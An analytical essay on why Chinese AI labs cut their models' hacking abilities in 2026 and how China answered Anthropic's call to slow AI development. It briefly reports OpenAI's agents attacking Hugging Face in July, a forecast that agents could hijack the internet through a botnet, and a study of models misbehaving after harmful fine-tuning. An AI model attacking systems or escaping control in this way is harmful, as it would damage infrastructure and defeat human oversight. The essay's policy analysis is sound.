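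Anthropic built a model that was very good at hacking and restricted who could use it, while the Chinese companies Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking ability. Reducing the ability makes more sense for a developer that wants to publish its weights, because a downloaded model's refusals are easy to remove, but adding a missing skill requires more training. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing attack material from the training data a good balance of cost and effectiveness, though not a complete solution. Removing it also makes the model less useful to people who test a bank's defenses, because they need many of the same skills as attackers.

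### Four explanations for the change

Labs might have acted on what they found in their own models. This explanation best fits Z.ai, which linked its August delay to its own results when it announced it. It fits the autumn changes less well. Labs responding to their own tests would probably have acted at different times, as each one's models reached a worrying level, but Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba made their changes within weeks of each other. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who came from OpenAI, said in November that models' hacking ability "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm", which is a forecast about models in general rather than something Tencent had measured in Hy4. Much of the public evidence about Kimi K3's hacking came from the British and American tests in July, so even if Moonshot was reacting to findings about its own model, some of them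 were probably Western.

Z.ai's procedure is consistent with imitation of Western labs. It gave selected partners access, limited sensitive functions to verified users and talked about defenders, all after Project Glasswing. But the outcome differed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with OpenAI and Anthropic's lasting requirement that organizations register to use the models best at hacking. Imitation is an even weaker explanation for Moonshot's and Tencent's decisions in the autumn, since they could have restricted access as Anthropic did but changed their models instead.

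Government pressure is the explanation that best fits the order of events. The consultations began in June, the draft followed on 16 October, and by 29 October Concordia AI had reported that Moonshot had curbed the hacking ability of its Kimi models. The labs' changes also closely match the draft, which would ban exports of AI that can attack sensitive systems. The labs reduced their models' ability to attack while improving defense. Pressure could also have had some influence in August, because Z.ai had taken part in the closed-door talks and knew that officials were considering controls.

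There is also direct evidence that the state affects what Z.ai publishes. Z.ai later removed its public ledger of software flaws, Colville reports, and now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state databases. China regulates how companies disclose such flaws, and Colville takes the change as a sign that labs can be open only as far as the government allows.

Moonshot had at most 13 days between the draft and Concordia's report, too little time to retrain a large model from scratch. It could have adjusted a nearly finished model in that time, or started earlier. If it started earlier, the published draft can't have been the cause, though the private consultations could have been.

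Commercial motives best explain Alibaba's decision to keep its weights private. A company that does so can charge everyone who uses its best model, and Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, which will be expensive to build. The draft gave it another reason by leaving paid access unrestricted. Commercial motives don't easily explain why Tencent and Moonshot made their models worse at hacking, unless government action had led them to expect that models able to attack would be harder to sell abroad.

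Z.ai's August warning about GLM-5.3 can fairly be called its own judgment, since it rested on the company's own measurements and gave customers and regulators a reason for caution. The autumn changes are weaker evidence of danger than their number suggests. If Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba were all responding to the Ministry of Commerce, their decisions reflect one judgment, which was partly about trade. An internal test of Kimi K3.1 Pro or Hy4 from before June, with a recommendation to reduce the model's hacking ability, would be good evidence that its developer had judged the risk independently.

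## Was China's rejection of the 2026 call to slow down a separate judgment of risk?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Within two days China's Foreign Ministry had warned against "fear-mongering", and a DeepSeek engineer had compared Anthropic's control of advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Few of the people who objected said that China had looked at the danger and found it small.

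### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. He writes that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to control them. The second reason is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little damage, but based on the speed of progress, he worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better behaved, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

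He proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that he describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He thinks an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't want companies to stop training models.

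Amodei also wants the United States to lead China by as much as possible. In a passage that the AI policy researcher Zilan Qian quotes in ChinaTalk, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian regimes, because otherwise Chinese projects will overtake them. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would pursue this lead through restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorized distillation.

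The size of the lead explains why Amodei ties the two subjects together. If Chinese labs are about seven months behind, as Epoch AI estimated, democracies acting alone could slow down by about seven months before China caught up. That is well short of a year or two, so he needs either a bigger lead or China's agreement, and he asks for both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still wants coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

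### Why a refusal is hard to read

The essay argues that AI is dangerous, that companies should slow down, and that China must stay behind, so anyone in China who responds to it is responding to all of these claims at once. Suppose an official in Beijing believes that a joint slowdown would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 5%, and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100. The slowdown is then worth 5 to him. If the same deal would leave China permanently behind, and he counts that as a loss of 10, he will refuse, even if his estimate of the danger is as high as Amodei's.

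The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The result depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and whether there is a prize at all. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The newspaper's commentator thinks Amodei assumes that China would sprint. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. Yet Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

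A two-player model leaves out a lot, and a laggard with fewer chips would at least move more slowly. But if the model is roughly right, a joint slowdown depends on what China believes about the danger, and export controls don't inform that belief. They may even make Chinese readers less willing to listen. Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, calls it unrealistic to label China a "grave danger" and expect it to negotiate.

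### What people in China said

On 14 September, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American national security. Guo answered that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper global governance, according to Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026). He was defending China against the charge of being a threat, and gave no view on whether AI agents might escape control. On the same day, the standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, which warns that progress might escape human foresight and control.

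China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, complained about American conduct in an article published on 12 September, the same day as Amodei's essay. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he wrote that "certain countries" use national security as a pretext for restricting technology and building closed systems. He can't have been answering Amodei, so the grievance predates the essay.

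State newspapers focused on Amodei's motives. On 13 September Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* counted 12 mentions of China in the essay. Five days later the newspaper concluded that American executives' real aim was to keep dominating the market. It pointed out that news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion on the stock market had come out the day before the essay, and that the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power. It did accept that AI raises legitimate safety concerns.

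China's state media are a poor guide to what people there think about risk. Colville's *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* describes how three state outlets covered a study in *Nature*, which found that training a model on a small set of harmful data can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The study found this weakness in both an OpenAI model and Alibaba's Qwen, but the outlets implied that it had tested ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

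The academics' comments appeared mostly in Global Times, which chose whom to quote. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei was protecting Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that audits and compliance rules would slow small companies more than leading ones. Liu Shaoshan, who runs a robotics program at a Shenzhen institute and once worked with Amodei, came closest to disputing the danger. He said technology companies have strong incentives to make AI seem more dangerous than it is, but he also said long-term risks should be taken seriously.

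Zeng Yi, a well-known Chinese scientist, asked for a slowdown eight months before Amodei did. In January, he told *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that current safety methods would probably fail with superintelligent AI and that countries should slow the race towards it (Colville, 2026, *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan*). He recommended doing this through Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, not through an alliance of democracies.

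Huawei's Eric Xu gave the most revealing answer among company leaders. He told journalists on 17 September that American developers have so much computing power that maybe only they know how advanced their models are, so Chinese developers may not yet be able to feel the same risks (*Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, a Reuters report in The Standard). Stan (2026), in *'Speed up their pace'*, reports that an Oxford researcher agrees with this premise.

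Xu did not say that the Americans were wrong. He suggested speeding up, which would give Chinese labs evidence of their own, but if the danger is losing control of a model, they would get that evidence by losing control of one. Catherine Thorbecke suggests a safer way in The Korea Times: companies and researchers in the two countries could exchange safety information directly.

### A DeepSeek engineer's post

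Liu Shengyu writes kernels at DeepSeek, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. In a personal blog post after the release of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, he predicted that society would move towards either communism or the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies own the best technology and everyone else has only weak AI. ChinaTalk dates the post to 13 September, while the South Korean news site iNews24 dates it to the 14th and reports that it had more than 100,000 views in two days.

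Liu thinks AI can do harm, and he expects it to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year. But he writes that if he slacked off or sabotaged the training of DeepSeek's models, other companies would carry on and end his career anyway. Since everyone is so set on destroying themselves, he writes, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." He is describing an incentive to keep working, and he says little about how likely a catastrophe is.

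He also fears what would happen if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI, and he makes the comparison with Hitler to express that fear. He wants the best AI to be open and cheap, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Liu doesn't discuss Amodei's proposal in the passages that ChinaTalk translates, though news reports treated his post as a rejection of the slowdown. On 15 September he wrote that his dislike of Anthropic hadn't been the point of the post and that it was only his personal view.

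The post is not DeepSeek's position either. ChinaTalk reported on 18 September that the company had neither commented in support of Liu nor asked him to take the post down. Liu's expertise is in making chips run fast, and nothing he wrote suggests he had seen the results of DeepSeek's safety tests. Online readers overwhelmingly sided with him, and some called Amodei's talk of major risks alarmist.

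### A smaller danger, another danger or the wrong messenger?

Some Chinese experts and executives may think the danger is further off. In November 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that AI would not surpass humans for "a very long time", and a month later Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said it would take at least 20 years to match them. Both men disagreed with Anthropic and OpenAI, which had talked of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. But a botnet can do harm without matching humans at everything, and they spoke before the attack on Hugging Face. The official statements don't support the idea that China rejected the call because it saw the danger as distant. Xi told Trump in September that "AI must be kept under human control", and TC260 had just said that AI was already accelerating itself.

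A second possibility is that they rank another danger first, such as a few companies controlling AI or the United States shutting China out. This fits Liu and Chen best. The timing fits too, since Xi had already made a strong case for open source in July, as ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses. Some Western lab leaders also fear concentrated power. Sam Altman of OpenAI names it as one of the two main risks, alongside loss of control, according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). Amodei shares the fear, but he is worried about Beijing. He and Liu each keep building partly because they expect something terrible if the other side builds powerful AI first, and neither has to think AI is safe to reason this way.

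Distrust of Anthropic explains most of what the newspapers and academics said. They discussed Anthropic's share sale, its competitors and its wish to write the rules, but said much less about whether the botnet forecast was plausible. Global Times argued that if Anthropic believed in slowing down, it would have slowed its own work. That is a fair point about sincerity, but Liu's post contains the reply that someone can believe a race is destructive and still keep racing because stopping alone would achieve nothing.

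The reactions to the essay are therefore little evidence that China thinks the danger is lower. They are better evidence that its engineers and security officials rank risks differently, and that its commentators are distrustful.

### Distrust still follows the other side

It is reasonable to discount a warning from someone who profits from it. Suppose a Chinese analyst puts the chance of a botnet disaster at 20%. She thinks Amodei would have issued his warning with 90% probability whether or not the danger was real, because it helps him sell shares. She then learns nothing from the warning and should stay at 20%. If she thinks he would warn with 90% probability when the danger is real and 60% when it isn't, she should raise her estimate to 27%. She has reason to lower her estimate only if she thinks he is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is.

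Distrust can thus justify ignoring Amodei, but it rarely justifies believing the opposite of what he says. Automatically taking the opposite view is anticonformity, which depends on Anthropic's view as much as repeating the warning does. Suppose Amodei puts the risk at 30% and a critic automatically answers 10%, for an average of 20%. If Amodei had said 35%, the critic would have answered 5%, and the average would still be 20%. Averaging the two views therefore cancels whatever Amodei knew and adds no information from China.

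The Chinese distrust also draws partly on Western sources. To argue that Amodei had selfish motives, Global Times cited the BBC, *The Atlantic*, the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya and David Sacks, a former White House AI official who called the proposal "a regulatory capture". A Western reader who already knows these critics learns little when Global Times repeats their doubts.

Chinese commentators may also misjudge Amodei. ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang writes that political analysts in Beijing use balance sheets and polls to explain what American executives do, and often miss how sincerely those executives hold their beliefs. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic used its share prospectus to tell prospective investors about existential dangers. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this doesn't prove sincerity, but it is some evidence that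 the warnings aren't just advertising.

Whatever its motives, a Chinese lab could check the evidence itself. METR has published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved in July, and the lab could run large groups of its own agents in a closed environment to see whether they do anything similar. If they didn't, its rejection of Amodei's forecast would count as a separate judgment, however much it disliked him.

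### Nationality or market position?

Americans disagreed about the essay too. Within two days, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

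Some Americans distrusted Amodei as much as the Chinese academics did. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to regulate. But he doesn't dismiss the danger. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and he objects to letting the industry police itself.

American companies had also been arguing among themselves before the essay. Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*, a *Wall Street Journal* article from July, describes founders who resented Anthropic for competing with its own customers and were skeptical of its warnings about open models. Nvidia and Microsoft signed a letter supporting open models, and Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on them. The dispute shows that Chinese labs weren't alone in suspecting Anthropic's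 motives, though it wasn't a response to the slowdown proposal.

Nationality predicts these positions poorly, since Trump, Sacks and Palihapitiya are American and Zeng Yi is Chinese. Market position predicts them somewhat better. The leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, favored slowing down, while many of the skeptics sell chips, use cheap open models or are trying to catch up. Musk is an exception, because xAI is behind the leaders but he endorsed the essay.

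With so few cases, this is only a rough pattern, and it has two possible causes. A leading lab gains if everyone slows down while it is ahead. It also sees the most advanced models first, as Xu pointed out, so it may be more worried because it has better evidence. A leading Chinese lab would help separate the effect of nationality from the effect of being ahead, but all the leading labs are American.

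### Sixteen models in September

NDTV, citing a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September and that American labs launched 10 to 12. NDTV Profit, also drawing on Nikkei's reporting, presents the Chinese figure as a sign that Chinese companies have little appetite for slowing down.

The two numbers don't measure the same thing. The American one includes variants and updates as well as new models, and NDTV gives no source for it. It also covers only five companies, so each American company released more models on average (2 to 2.4) than each Chinese one (1.6).

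Even a perfect count of releases would be weak evidence of how labs judge risk. A model released in late September had probably been in development long before the essay came out on the 12th, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra in the first days of the month. Amodei wants companies to slow the growth of capabilities, and one large advance could matter more than a dozen small updates. Comparing September with the months before and after would show whether anyone changed pace, but not why, especially as both sides need to impress investors. Moonshot had just raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion, and DeepSeek had nearly completed a $12 billion round.

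### How far ahead is far enough?

American refusals to slow down are also hard to interpret, because many of them depend on beliefs about China. Qian calls this the "but China" argument. When people in Washington told her that the United States should get further ahead before slowing down, she asked how far would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Judging from American policy, she thinks the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", which would mean that no lead is large enough to start slowing down.

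She argues that Americans overrate several of China's advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is of limited use without advanced chips. A few famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so despite China's supposed advantage in data, labs in both countries start training their models on largely the same, mostly Western, internet. She thinks none of these advantages would let China overtake the United States during a slowdown.

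Qian makes a good case that these advantages won't close the gap soon, but the existing gap may be too small for what Amodei wants. CAISI put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the American frontier in hacking, the ability that worries Amodei most. If American labs paused for a year, a Chinese lab would probably match them before the year was over, even if China had no hidden strengths.

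Her argument applies most directly to Trump. He says the United States can't slow down because whoever wins AI wins, which is a claim about China's progress and the value of winning. It is no more evidence about whether agents will escape human control than Guo's complaint about fear-mongering is.
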